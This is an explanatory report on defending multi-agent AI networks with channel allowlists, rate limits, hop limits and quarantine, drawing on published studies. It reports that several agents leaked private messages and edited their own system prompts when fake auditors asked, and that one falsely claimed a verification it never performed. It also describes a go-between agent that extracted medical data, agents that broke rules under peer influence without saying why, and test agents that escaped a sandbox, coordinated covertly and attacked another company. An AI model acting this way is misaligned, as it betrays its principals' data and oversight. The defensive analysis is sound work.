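Code could require each comment to cite a record of what the agent observed, and treat a comment without one as carrying no evidence. A reader would still have to check whether ten citations led back to the same post, because 42 agents that have all read one accusation provide only one source.

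#### Three auditors who vouched for each other

The researchers also exploited agents' caution. They registered three agents with official-sounding names, which required only the platform's standard registration. Each wrote separately to a victim about the same invented audit, in different words, and named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm the story. A victim that tried to verify the claim with either of them was therefore asking the attacker. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several.

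Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged direct messages with, a summary of each conversation, and the times and message counts. Another followed a checklist and revealed its earlier interactions. A third ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, where it could influence everything the agent did afterwards. One agent reported that it had completed the verification, but the system's logs contained no sign of it.

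Some agents refused, and one remarked that "a chorus is not a credential". Verifying identities would have done little to protect the others, even with a rule requiring three signatures, because the attacker controlled all three genuine accounts. A registry helps against this attack only if it records who controls each agent, so that software can count three agents with one owner as one source.

Limits on actions would again have contained the damage. An agent that needs its principal's approval to release private messages or edit its system prompt cannot do either on auditors' requests alone, however many it receives.

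#### A go-between that reworded the request

In the fourth attack, a principal had entrusted an agent with details of a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. The researchers, who never wrote to this first agent, told a second agent that it was the first one's "onboarding buddy" and should ask the first about its setup and report back.

The go-between wrote its own friendly introduction and questions instead of copying the request, and neither contained any trace of the attacker. Over five messages, the other agent disclosed all four kinds of personal information, which the go-between passed on. The go-between's principal did not know that its agent had become part of an attack.

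The chain had only a few messages, so a traffic count would probably have looked normal. A text screen at the victim's end would have had only a polite questionnaire to check. Only someone who could trace the messages across both agents would see the chain. As in the payments example, rewording the request removed the sign of where it came from, but this time it also made the request more persuasive.

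Go-betweens reached people too. Some agents forwarded invented security alerts to their own principals, whom the attacker had never contacted.

#### Protective habits that spread

A few agents began to resist attacks without specific instructions. One had only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data, but it eventually began posting warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto about privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later repeated the manifesto's language when refusing attacks that had previously succeeded, and some new agents adopted its norms before encountering an attack.

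The forum that carried a false accusation to 42 agents also carried good advice, and a cap would have slowed both, which complicates the case for limiting the network. The advice also spread in much the same way as the accusation. Agents took up what was prominent and popular, which in this case happened to be sensible.

#### What the case studies can support

Microsoft Research presents these attacks as case studies and gives no controlled success rates. It reports that "many" agents answered the fake auditors, but not how many received the messages or how many times the researchers tried before an attack worked. The researchers had no matching network without guardrails for comparison, so it is unclear how much the guardrails helped. They also don't separate the results for the older GPT-4o agents from those for the GPT-5-class agents.

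Microsoft has compared these results with its earlier tests on an artificial marketplace, where prompt injection worked well against GPT-4o and two small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. In the network, even GPT-5 struggled. This suggests that the network made the difference but does not prove it, because the models and attacks also changed. Proving it would require running the same model against the same attack, first alone and then among other agents.

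Even so, the study shows that these failures can happen in a working system with votes, delays and usage limits. Microsoft Research recommends capping hops and messages, quarantining messages that appear to be spreading, and recording which agents sent what to whom. It also recommends training models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted input, so it does not see network limits as a substitute for checks.

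### When teammates change their minds

The growth rule assumes a fixed p, but an agent may become more likely to do something as more of its peers do it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of them had coordinated through notes in a shared software cache. In one note, an agent acknowledged that the exploit was outside the intended scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it."

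Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes an experiment at the security company Check Point that measured this kind of influence. The researchers placed an agent running on a frontier model in a finance team. Its instructions prohibited it from opening a certain folder, but it needed a file in that folder to finish its report. To obey the rule, it had to report the obstacle and leave the work unfinished until someone helped.

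Ten teammates posted updates on a shared board, which the agent saw before every step. Only the tested agent was a real model. The researchers wrote the teammates' messages, so they could repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. They counted a violation whenever the agent opened the folder.

In some runs the teammates tried to persuade the agent directly by insisting that the restriction no longer applied, arguing that a brief look would do less harm than leaving three tasks blocked, or asking the agent to return a favour. In others they agreed with the rule at the start and gave no argument, but some later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file.

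| What the teammates did | Violations without it | Violations with it |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction had gone | 33% | 11% |
| Argued from costs and benefits | 33% | 9% |
| Asked for a favour in return | 33% | 17% |
| One teammate reversed course | 33% | 48% |
| Four teammates reversed course | 44% | 74% |
| Eight teammates reversed course | 44% | 98% |

Direct pressure made the agent more obedient to the rule. When a teammate told the agent it was choosing the worse option, it replied that the rule was "categorical". Seeing others change course made it less obedient, although nobody asked it to follow. Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind looks like a sign of new information, while someone who argues from the outset for breaking a rule is easy to recognise as a source of pressure.

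Screens that look for manipulative wording are poorly suited to this problem, because the effective messages were ordinary status reports, while those with an obvious argument backfired. A filter strict enough to remove those reports would also remove much of what teammates need to tell each other.

In more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, the agent never gave a teammate's behavior as its reason. About 90 per cent of the time it gave no explanation, and otherwise it cited the unverified message that the restriction no longer applied. Staff who read only the agent's explanations would therefore miss its teammates' influence.

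The percentages should not be applied to other systems, because the researchers had adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule roughly half the time, which made it easy to sway in either direction. An agent that almost always obeys might be swayed much less. The baselines of 33 and 44 per cent come from different series, so the three attempts at persuasion and the eight reversals started from different rates. Laurmaa does not name the model, and Check Point has an interest in the result because it sells a product that blocks such actions. However, the steady rise from no reversals to four to eight is hard to explain as chance. In a follow-up, messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones.

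Agents can also conform when they have nothing to gain. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes an experiment in which researchers formed groups of at least 50 agents and assigned each agent one of two meaningless opinions, represented by random letters. Each agent saw a list of the others' current opinions and chose again, with no instruction to conform. Groups running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus ended in complete agreement. Those models are old, and agreeing on a meaningless letter has no downside, so Check Point's experiment is better evidence that peers can get an agent to break a rule.

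If agents influence each other in this way, R can rise during an outbreak. Suppose each affected agent writes to four others and p starts at 0.2, so that R is 0.8 and the chain should fade. If several agents act on the message anyway, and seeing them do so raises p to 0.3 for the rest, R rises to 1.2 and the chain begins to grow. A measurement of R from the first few hops would miss this increase.

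The experiment prohibited access to the folder only in the agent's instructions, which the agent could disobey. If the file system had blocked access, the violation rate would have been zero whether none or eight of the agent's teammates changed their minds.

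## The case for limiting which agents can message which

After the folder experiment, Laurmaa advises companies to enforce access rules outside the model. Supporters of network limits apply the same idea to messages. They assume that any agent may be fooled, so they decide beforehand which other agents it can reach. If the reporting agent cannot write to the payments agent, nobody can use it to send the payments agent a fraudulent request, however convincing.

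This argument needs fewer assumptions than the other three. Removing the channel between two agents stops a message even if nobody has written a rule against it, the sender has been deceived, and the receiving model would fall for the trick. It also blocks unforeseen attacks, without any component having to read the message.

### Three layouts for ten agents

A topology specifies which agents may send messages to which others. It is a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of agents and E is a set of ordered pairs. The pair (u, v) means that agent u may write to agent v. For v to write back, E must also contain (v, u). Under denial by default, the software that carries the messages delivers one from u to v only if (u, v) is in E, which makes E an allowlist.

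Developers often inherit a topology from the framework they build on. According to *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025), MetaGPT arranges its agents in a chain, AutoGen in a tree and CAMEL in a star. The table compares three layouts for ten agents. In the hub layout, one agent is the hub, and each of the other nine has one channel to it and one from it.

| Layout | One-way channels | Ordered pairs where the first agent can influence the second | Most hops needed | Channels to guard between one exposed agent and one dangerous one |
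|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to all | 90 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| Hub | 18 | 90 | 2 | 1 |
| One-way line | 9 | 45 | 9 | 1 |

The last column assumes that neither agent is the hub and that, in the line, the exposed agent comes first.

Moving from all-to-all to a hub removes four-fifths of the channels, but it doesn't reduce reach if the hub passes on whatever it receives. A fooled agent can still influence all nine others, one hop later. But everything it writes now goes through one channel, where a check can catch it. The line does reduce reach, since its first agent can influence nine others, its second eight, and so on down to none, for a total of 45 pairs.

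All-to-all is the fastest layout because any agent can message any other directly. It is also the most resilient, since if one of ten agents fails, the other nine can still exchange messages. A hub adds one hop, and everything stops if it fails. In a line of ten agents, work may need nine handovers, each with its own model call, and a failure in the middle cuts off every agent downstream.

The line is the easiest to inspect. Each of its channels carries one kind of message, so a developer can write a narrow schema for each, which few people would do for 90 channels. Messages on a line travel in only one direction, so reply loops and routing cycles cannot occur, but an agent that doesn't understand a message also cannot ask the sender what it meant.

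Fewer channels also mean a lower fan-out, the k in the growth rule R = k × p. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measured how unsupported claims spread. With no defense in place, R was 0.86 in a ring and 1.21 in a scale-free network, where a few agents have most of the connections, so layout alone moved R across the threshold of 1. But the paper's own defense made a larger difference than layout did. It adjusts how agents interact according to how far claims are spreading, and it kept R below 1 in every layout.

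Limiting the connections between agents can also save money. Most research on network layouts aims for better or cheaper results, with little attention to security. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists one method, AgentPrune, that cuts redundant channels purely to reduce token costs.

### Finding the paths in the payments example

To draw a topology for an existing group of agents, a company can start by listing the agents that read text from outside and the agents that have dangerous tools. It then finds every path from the first list to the second, and either removes the path or puts a check somewhere along it.

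In the payments example, only the mail agent reads text from strangers. The payments agent has the most dangerous tool, since it can move money. The reporting agent belongs on the second list too, because staff act on its reports.

The original mesh has 12 channels. A claim can travel from the mail agent to the payments agent by five routes that use no agent twice: directly, through the invoice agent, through the reporting agent, or through both in either order. Closing one or two of these routes leaves the others open. To cover all five, the company would have to guard at least three channels, such as the three that lead into the payments agent.

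Next, the company asks which channels the work requires. The mail agent has to pass invoices to the invoice agent, which has to send requests to the payments agent, which has to report what it has paid:

mail → invoice → payments → reporting

The company can remove the other nine channels, but automatic payment requires one route from the mail agent to the payments agent. The fraudster used that route, so limiting the network would not have prevented this fraud. But it would have left only one channel into the payments agent, where a single check of account numbers against the supplier register would cover every request from another agent.

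The map also shows which channels the company can restore with little added risk. If the payments agent often needs to ask about a missing order number, a channel back to the invoice agent creates no new route from the outside to the money, although it makes a reply loop possible. A direct channel from the mail agent to the payments agent for urgent invoices would be much riskier, because it would bypass the check.

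Some paths between agents go through people. The reporting agent can no longer write to the payments agent, but it still writes to staff, who can update the register. If it falsely tells them that a supplier has changed banks and someone enters the new number on that basis, that number gets past the check.

Tracing how an injection could spread requires a map of which agents use which other agents' output. A chart of who gives orders to whom can miss these paths. For example, a mail agent with no authority over a payments agent would look unrelated to it on such a chart, even if the payments agent uses its output. *Airlock* (2026), a design for containing misbehaving agents, records the two kinds of relationship separately, as a tree of delegated authority and a graph of whose output went into whose work.

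### Deciding where to check first

A large network may have too many paths for anyone to examine, and a model that screens every message adds delay and false alarms. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for ranking channels without waiting for an attack. It scores each channel on eight measures. Six depend only on the network's layout, such as how many of the shortest routes use the channel and whether any other route exists. The other two measure how far accuracy on ordinary tasks falls when the researchers remove the channel or replace its messages with empty filler.

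They tested the ranking on eight layouts, three kinds of work and five open-weight models. On average, a fifth of the channels accounted for more than half of the successful attacks. In a customer service system, the tenth of channels that the method ranked highest carried 33.9 per cent of successful attacks, compared with 15.5 per cent for a tenth chosen at random. When the researchers put a detector on a fifth of the channels, it prevented 32.2 per cent of attacks if they chose the channels by ranking and 14.0 per cent if they chose at random. Choosing by ranking also interfered more with legitimate work. The system kept 93.3 per cent of its normal performance, compared with 97.4 per cent under random placement.

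Two-thirds of the attacks still succeeded, so the ranking is useful for deciding where to begin but far too weak to protect payments by itself. The team also counted any wrong final answer as a success for the attacker. Because they inserted the corrupted content directly into a channel, a channel can rank high even if no outsider could reach it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest ranking only the exposed channels when a company knows which those are.

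They also measured how close each channel was to the system's nearest decision or action, but this did not improve the ranking enough to be worth measuring. So a company that guarded only the last channel before the payments agent might miss corruption that had already shaped the request.

### The layout comparison in *Mind Viruses*

Papadopoulos and colleagues ran their six-agent coding team in two layouts. In one, the infected agent could message all five other agents. In the other, it could message only one, which could message the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the ideology in the second layout. The message tended to stall at the second hop, although in some trials the intermediate agent passed it on successfully.

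This result is weaker support for sparse networks than it appears, because the attack was poorly matched to the second layout. The researchers had evolved the starting messages on the fully connected team, where a message could score well by persuading agents that heard it directly from the infected one, with little need for those agents to persuade others. When the researchers later evolved messages on two-hop chains, in the experiment with brief meetings, some kept spreading for ten hops. A fairer comparison would use messages evolved on the sparse layout.

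The same caution applies to a result in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*. Two known attacks succeeded between 36.7 and 76.7 per cent of the time against single agents but never against Magentic-One, a multi-agent system. Both attacks came from work on single models or agents, so their failure is weak evidence of how well a system would resist an attacker who plans around its layout. It is safer to assume that attackers know the layout, as Li and colleagues do in their tests.

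Sparse layouts still make attacks harder, because an attacker can't write to the target directly, as they could on an open team, and needs a message that survives retelling by an intermediary. That protection disappears if the agents share a computer. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that in current agent teams, compromising one agent is enough to gain access to the underlying machine, and an attacker who has the machine doesn't need to persuade the other agents.

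### What a hub concentrates

A company that sends all messages between its agents through a hub can write its rules once and apply them to every message. But whoever controls the hub can withhold any message, and a mistake in the rules affects every agent at once.

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) examines this problem in SAGA, a system that governs which agents may contact which. An attacker who takes over one of SAGA's central components, or its database, can make it reject valid messages. The damage is limited to the agents the attacker targets. Administrators can restore contact by restarting the corrupted component, but errors made before the restart may be permanent. The paper proposes making both the controller and the database Byzantine fault-tolerant, which means running several copies that together give correct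 answers even if an attacker controls some of them. This removes the single point of failure but requires more machines and adds delay.

*Airlock* accepts the risk instead. Its design requires the operating system, the message broker, the coordinator and the gateway that carries out actions all to be trustworthy. It allows for crashes and slow connections but not for an attacker inside any of these components.

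The hub should also be ordinary code. If it is a language model, it reads the messages it is supposed to control, so instructions in those messages can change how it routes them. A program that only checks the sender and receiver against an allowlist avoids this problem because it doesn't interpret the messages. A language model can still plan the work while the program enforces the allowlist.

### AG2's hub and its defaults

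AG2, a framework for building groups of agents, has a hub made of ordinary code. Its *Hub & Identity* describes a rule that a developer can attach to each agent. The rule can list which agents that agent may message and which may message it. It can also limit how many levels deep a task may be delegated, how many messages can wait in the agent's inbox and how many it can send per minute. The sample rule allows messages to two named agents, two levels of delegation, 100 waiting messages and 60 sent messages per minute.

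AG2's *Governance & Audit* describes when the hub makes each check. Before recording a message, the hub checks the sender's outbound list, the delegation depth and each recipient's inbox. If an inbox is full, it returns an error to the sender. Just before delivery, it checks the recipient's inbound list. If that list blocks the message, the hub skips the recipient without telling the sender, so the sender may wait for a reply from an agent that never received the message.

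AG2's interactive demonstration shows the rate limit among the rules on every message, but the documentation states that the in-process hub stores the number without enforcing it, so setting 60 a minute on that hub doesn't limit messages.

By default, an agent on the hub can message any other agent, with no limit on how often. AG2 labels an agent without a rule "default permissive". A new hub also accepts any agent under any name. AG2 considers this acceptable while all the agents run inside one program, and its software will not open such a hub to other machines. Ten agents on default settings therefore connect through a hub, but all 90 channels between them are open, as in a mesh.

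AG2 also lets developers limit the form of an exchange. In a "consulting" channel, one agent asks, the other answers, and the hub closes the channel. In a "conversation", either side can write at any time until someone closes the channel or it expires. Anthropic's two shop agents could not have chatted all night over consulting channels without repeatedly opening new ones.

Permissive defaults have been a security problem in a commercial product too. The Hacker News (2025) reports that ServiceNow's Now Assist grouped agents into the same team by default and made each one discoverable to the others once published. The security company AppOmni found that an attacker could plant text that led a harmless agent to use a more powerful teammate for unauthorised actions, even with ServiceNow's protection features on. AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for such systems, recommends isolating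 agents by duty and supervising their actions.

### Channels that nobody declared

A map shows only the channels that somebody has thought of. Two agents that aren't allowed to message each other can still communicate if one can write to a folder, ticket queue or calendar that the other can read. The coding team in *Mind Viruses* had this kind of gap, since its uninfected agents could communicate through shared files as well as messages.

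The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used such a gap. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them from one another, so the intended topology had no channels. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. They had found the board through an internal service for installing software, which was not designed to keep its users apart. If all 1,200 could read and write there, the real topology had up to 1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800 one-way channels.

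More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message, and about 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts of their work to others. METR also found less important boards, so closing the main one might not have stopped the agents from communicating.

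These figures are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts, and knew that their data missed a small part of the activity.

The incident is strong evidence against trusting a topology that exists only in a configuration file. It is also evidence that real isolation would have been valuable, because METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks. A permitted way to report such tasks might therefore have made agents less likely to look for other channels, though METR did not test this.

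A company can reduce the gap by mapping what each agent can access instead of which agents it is supposed to talk to. Each shared file, queue or service is a separate point on the map, with a line from every agent that can write to it and a line to every agent that can read it. The company then gives agents separate workspaces, makes shared material read-only where possible, and denies all other access. Docker's *Organization governance* describes a product that works this way for sandboxes, the closed environments in which agents run. The sandboxes can reach, mount and use only what an administrator's policy allows.

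Blocking by default cannot close a channel inside a service the agents need for their work. An administrator at OpenAI who had blocked everything except software installation would still have left the message board open. In such cases, the service has to keep its users' activity separate. *Airlock* states a similar limit. Its software checks every registered message and action, but the paper does not claim that the software stops agents that adapt to evade it.

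### Partners that nobody knows in advance

Fixed allowlists suit a company that owns all its agents and knows what each one does, but they work badly when the set of agents keeps changing. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) observes that agent communication graphs are "not known at design time", because an orchestrator may create sub-agents during a task. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers, can restrict which programs may contact which, but an administrator has to identify those programs at deployment. The paper concludes that no suitable policy language exists yet for groups of agents that change.

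Open networks have the same problem with outside partners. A purchasing agent that uses A2A's agent cards to find new suppliers can't work only from a list of known ones. If staff have to approve each supplier's agent before the first message, the company loses much of the speed it wanted. But letting any supplier's agent write to any of the company's agents removes all the protection the topology provided.

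The company could let strangers message only one agent, which has no dangerous tools, and apply its fixed map to every agent behind it. This keeps the list of exposed agents short, so the path analysis still works, though it doesn't make the strangers' messages safe.

For sub-agents created during a task, a company can limit what each may do without knowing in advance which ones will exist. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives every resource r a score, blast(r), from 0 to 1 for the damage its misuse could cause. An agent at position i in a chain of delegation can then use only:

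R(Sᵢ) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ βmax − βused }

R(Sᵢ) is the set of resources within the scope the agent received, βmax is the agent's ceiling, and βused is what the chain has used so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading an invoice scores 0.1, sending a payment scores 0.5, and a sub-agent has a ceiling of 0.6. If the chain has used 0.2, 0.4 remains, so the sub-agent can read invoices but cannot pay them. It can't get a fresh budget by creating another sub-agent, because the new one inherits what the chain has used.

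The paper proves that, as with AgentROA's envelopes, the set can never grow along the chain, so an attacker who compromises a sub-agent gets at most what that sub-agent's position allows. The proof covers only a single chain, so a company that runs many sub-agents side by side would also need a limit on their total. People set the scores by estimating risk, and if someone sets the score for payments too low, the software will apply the wrong limit at every step.

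## What outbound rate limits stop and what they miss

An allowlist controls which agents may write to each other but not how often, so two agents with good reason to correspond can still fall into a reply loop. An outbound rate limit caps how many messages an agent may send in a given period.

### Why the cap belongs with the sender

Suppose an attacker controls one of ten agents and can use it to write to the other nine. If each receiver accepts up to five messages a minute from any one sender, the attacker can still send 45 a minute. An outbound cap of five a minute limits the attacker to five in total, no matter how many other agents there are.

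An inbound cap that counts all senders together can help the attacker. AG2's sample rule lets 100 messages wait in an agent's inbox. At 60 messages a minute, one hostile agent could fill a busy payments agent's inbox in under two minutes, and the hub would then reject the invoice agent's valid requests. Inbound caps are still useful against many senders that each stay within their own limit, so a company may want both inbound and outbound limits.

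An outbound rate limit has to operate outside the model, because a manipulated agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. The software that carries the messages can count them and block any over the limit without examining their content.

### The token bucket

Many rate limiters use a token bucket. The tokens here are permits to send, not the word fragments that a model processes. The bucket holds at most b permits and starts full. Each message uses one, and the software adds r permits a minute until the bucket is full again. If the bucket is empty, the software refuses the message or holds it back. In t minutes an agent can therefore send at most:

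b + rt messages

The burst b lets an agent write to several others at once when a task requires it, and the rate r sets its long-run pace. With b = 5 and r = 2 a minute, an agent can send at most 5 + 2 × 12 = 29 messages in 12 minutes, and ten agents can send at most 290. Without the limit, a single agent stuck in a loop that sends five messages a second would send 3,600 in that time.

This bucket does not stop problems that build more slowly. The forwarding chain that Microsoft set off used roughly 17 model calls per agent in about 12 minutes, and it ended only when the agents reached their action limits. Even if every call had sent a message, the bucket would not have stopped the chain. The OpenAI agents on the unsanctioned message board posted about 58 messages and files each, which the bucket would have allowed within half an hour. The bucket also would not have counted these posts, because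 the board was not one of the channels meant for messages.

### Hop limits and repeated messages

A hop limit works on the chain, however slowly the chain moves. If each agent passes a message to three others and the software stops it after four hops, one message can cause at most this many more:

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120

A fifth hop would add another 243. The limit also ends reply loops and routing cycles, because every reply counts as a hop. A limit of four would have stopped Microsoft's chain before it returned to the first agent. But a line of ten agents needs nine hops for its ordinary work, so the company has to set the limit above the longest legitimate route.

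The infrastructure must keep the count. If the count is part of the message text, a model may drop it while summarising, or follow an injected instruction to write zero. The software should attach the count separately and work it out from what the sender has read:

new count = 1 + the highest count among the messages read for this task

This rule survives rewording because it doesn't compare any words, but the software must have a record of which messages shaped the new one. In its own tracing, *Airlock* cautiously treats everything delivered to an agent as used unless the agent's run declares which inputs it used. With that default, a coordinator that reads many long chains would quickly reach the limit and stop sending messages. An agent that saves a claim in memory and repeats it in a later task would restart the count at zero, unless the stored note also included the count.

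The evidence for hop limits is indirect. *OrchestraBench* (2026) measured how far a hidden fault spread in pipelines of different lengths. Its average measure of spread was 0.9 at a depth of three, 2.7 at five and 4.6 at seven. Faults spread less in shorter pipelines, but the benchmark did not test the effect of cutting off messages within a pipeline.

With duplicate suppression, the software stores a fingerprint of each message and refuses any later message with the same one. This works against exact copies, but *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-copying instructions, found that copies resisted exact matching when each model retold them in its own words, though the retelling also weakened them. Comparing meanings would catch more copies, but it would also catch genuine invoices that differ only in a number. To stop a routing cycle, the software can ignore the wording and refuse to send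 the same invoice query to the same agent a third time.

### A budget for the whole task

A token bucket refills, so a loop that stays below the limit can run forever. A per-task budget prevents this because it doesn't refill. *Bounded Agents* sets six ceilings at the start of a session, including the depth of delegation, the computing cost and the number of irreversible effects. The infrastructure tracks them and deducts each use before the action runs, and the agents cannot negotiate the ceilings. A task that only summarises invoices can have a ceiling of zero irreversible effects, which would block any payment. A task that pays invoices needs a ceiling of at least one, and that ceiling doesn't restrict which account the money goes to.

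Whether a rate limit holds depends partly on when it is checked. *CypherMAS* (2026), a benchmark for message routing, caps each run at 2,048 sends but checks the total only at the start of a round, so agents acting at the same time in the last round can exceed the cap. The software never delivers those late messages, but a check once a round would be too late for payments.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the budget runs out. In *POIROT* (2026), agents consult each other to find the cause of a failure, and each agent gets eight calls to its model. After the eighth call, the software prompts the agent to give its final answer immediately, so the group still produces a result.

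A limit can also miss a loop because it applies in the wrong place. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists the limits that agent frameworks offer, such as maximum turns, timeouts and retry limits, and argues that at least one of them must cover the path by which the loop feeds itself. Suppose an agent may take ten turns per run, and every incoming message starts a new run. Two agents in a reply loop use one turn per run and never reach ten. A budget shared across all the task's runs would eventually run out and stop the loop.

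### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of seven packages that includes circuit breakers and a kill switch. A circuit breaker automatically blocks an agent whose activity looks abnormal, and a kill switch terminates the agent.

Microsoft's *Tutorial 14 — Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* describes a token bucket for each agent, whose size depends on the agent's privileges. A standard agent gets 20 requests a second with a burst of 40. An untrusted agent, in the "sandbox" level, gets 5 a second with a burst of 10, so it can still make 10 + 5 × 720 = 3,610 requests in 12 minutes. These defaults cover all kinds of requests and are far too high as a cap on messages, but developers can change them. In another Microsoft example, the toolkit's policy engine limits an agent to 100 calls a minute.

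A second limiter, for web services, combines a bucket for each agent (10 requests a second) with one that all agents share (100 a second), and refuses a request if either is empty. The shared bucket caps the total even if an attacker controls many agents. But ten agents at full speed use all of it, which can block requests from honest agents.

This limiter identifies the agent by a request header, and by default it counts all requests without the header as coming from one "anonymous" agent. An agent that could write its own header could get a full bucket each time it claimed a new name. A gateway should therefore set the header from a verified credential.

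The tutorial's circuit breaker computes a score:

score = (observed rate ÷ expected rate) × privilege gap

The gap is the number of levels between the agent and what it calls, with a minimum of 1. At a score of 10, the breaker blocks the agent until an operator resets it. The tutorial's combined example sets the expected rate at 10 calls a second over a 60-second window, but runs the rate limiter before the breaker. A standard agent can get at most 40 + 20 × 60 = 1,240 calls a minute past the limiter, or about 21 a second. When it calls its own level, the tutorial's formula gives a score of about 2.1, so the breaker would never trip. A company that copied the example would have a breaker that does nothing for most of its agents, and should set the expected rate from its own traffic.

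The kill switch in the same example fires after more than ten refused requests. The count has no time window, so an honest agent that retries immediately could trigger the switch within a second. Terminating an agent also rolls back its unfinished steps, but the toolkit cannot recall a bank transfer that has already gone through.

### What the extra time is worth

A rate limit slows a spreading message but does not by itself reduce the number of agents the message finally reaches. If nobody intervenes, an affected agent keeps sending until it has tried everyone it can write to. The benefit appears when someone removes affected agents. Suppose each message goes to a new recipient, succeeds with probability p, and staff stop each affected agent after T minutes. The growth number R then has an upper limit:

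R ≤ p × (b + rT)

The table gives that limit for p = 0.3.

| Burst (b) | Refill per minute (r) | Stopped after 1 minute | After 10 minutes | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 36.3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3.9 |

If the limit allows a burst of five messages, R can exceed 1 however fast staff respond, because an agent can send all five before anyone reacts, and 5 × 0.3 is 1.5. A small burst with a slow refill gives staff ten minutes to respond. That would severely restrict ordinary work, but the company could apply the limit only to messages to new recipients, so an agent that messages the same two colleagues all day would barely be affected.

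*AgentWorm* projects a similar pattern from success rates measured on five models. If each affected agent contacts five others per cycle and staff clean half of the affected agents each cycle, between 37 and 58 per cent of the population remains affected, because the message affects cleaned agents again. If each affected agent contacts only one other per cycle, the same cleaning eventually eliminates the message. The percentages are rough because the projection assumes 40,000 agents with equal numbers of contacts, but it supports combining contact limits with cleaning.

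A cap on messages may not limit how many agents read each one. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) applies the growth rule to published attack rates, the lowest of which is 10.7 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, R passes 1 with ten readers, and with twenty, an outbreak has an 85 per cent chance of never dying out. The true risk is lower, since a fooled reader also has to pass the message on. But one forum post to twenty agents would use only one permit, so the software should require one permit per recipient.

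### Stopping everything the message has touched

By the time anyone flags an agent, others may have read what it wrote. *Airlock* compared ways to respond, using seven agents on three sites. Stopping only the flagged agent prevented all further harmful actions in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling the whole workflow did so in all 42 but kept none of the unaffected work that was at risk. Quarantine, which pauses every agent that has read the bad output, directly or through others, also did so in all 42 and kept a median of 83 per cent of that work. A finer version, which can block an agent's dangerous actions without pausing it, kept a median of 100 per cent.

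Quarantine depends on a record of which agents read which messages. Starting from the flagged message, the software uses this record to trace every later reader, pauses those agents and holds their pending actions. The test supplied accurate alerts, but a company's own detectors may be less accurate. Quarantine can also be too slow. In an overloaded setup with up to 63 sites, records arrived as much as 91 seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs stayed clean after the alert. A rate limit helps because each agent sends fewer messages while the software catches up.

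Removing agents without closing the channel may achieve little. *Airlock* recounts that OpenAI halted its experiments and wiped the store that held the agents' first message board. Within two days, newly started agents had built another.

### Choosing a limit

Normal traffic is a starting point for setting the limit, but a limit based on the average can be too low for busy days. With b = 5 and r = 2, the invoice agent needs more than eight hours to pass on 1,000 invoices that arrive together at the end of the month. An urgent invoice at the back of a queue of 200 waits more than an hour and a half. The company can raise the limit on known busy days or give urgent messages a separate bucket. Staff or code must decide which messages are urgent, because a manipulated agent could label everything urgent.

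*Mind the Web* (2025), a study of agents that browse websites, suggests setting the quota according to the task. A request to summarise a page should need few actions, so a burst of posting would stand out. If a model estimates the quota, it should do so from the user's request before it reads the page, because text on the page could otherwise lead it to set a larger one.

Breakers have the same trade-off between protection and interruption. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 400 simulated trading agents received a fake headline and sold, and the price fell by about 9.6 per cent. An automatic freeze on orders cut the fall to 1.1 per cent. In calm hours, the freeze interrupted trading 2.4 times an hour with agents modelled on Gemini, or 1.5 times with a looser threshold. With agents modelled on DeepSeek, it interrupted trading 0.6 and 0.2 times an hour, so a threshold that suits one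 model may not suit another. The study measured prices in a simulated market, not messages, but a company tuning a message breaker faces the same choice.

The simulation also shows the danger of a moving baseline. Under a rule modelled on those of US exchanges, trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. The fake headline triggered no pause in 300 runs, because the agents' sales arrived over four minutes and pulled the average down with the price. A message breaker that keeps updating its baseline could miss a slow rise in messages in the same way.

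Refused messages also add load when agents retry them. If the software refuses a share f of attempts and agents retry until they succeed, each message takes on average 1 ÷ (1 − f) attempts. That is two attempts at 50 per cent refusals and ten at 90 per cent, so retries add the most load when the system has the least spare capacity. The toolkit gives a refused sender a wait time, and warns senders once they have used 80 per cent of their allowance. Ordinary code should handle the retries, with longer waits after each failure and a fixed number of attempts. Each retry should keep the original message's ID, so that duplicate suppression prevents a second payment if the first request did get through.

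### Attacks that stay under the limit

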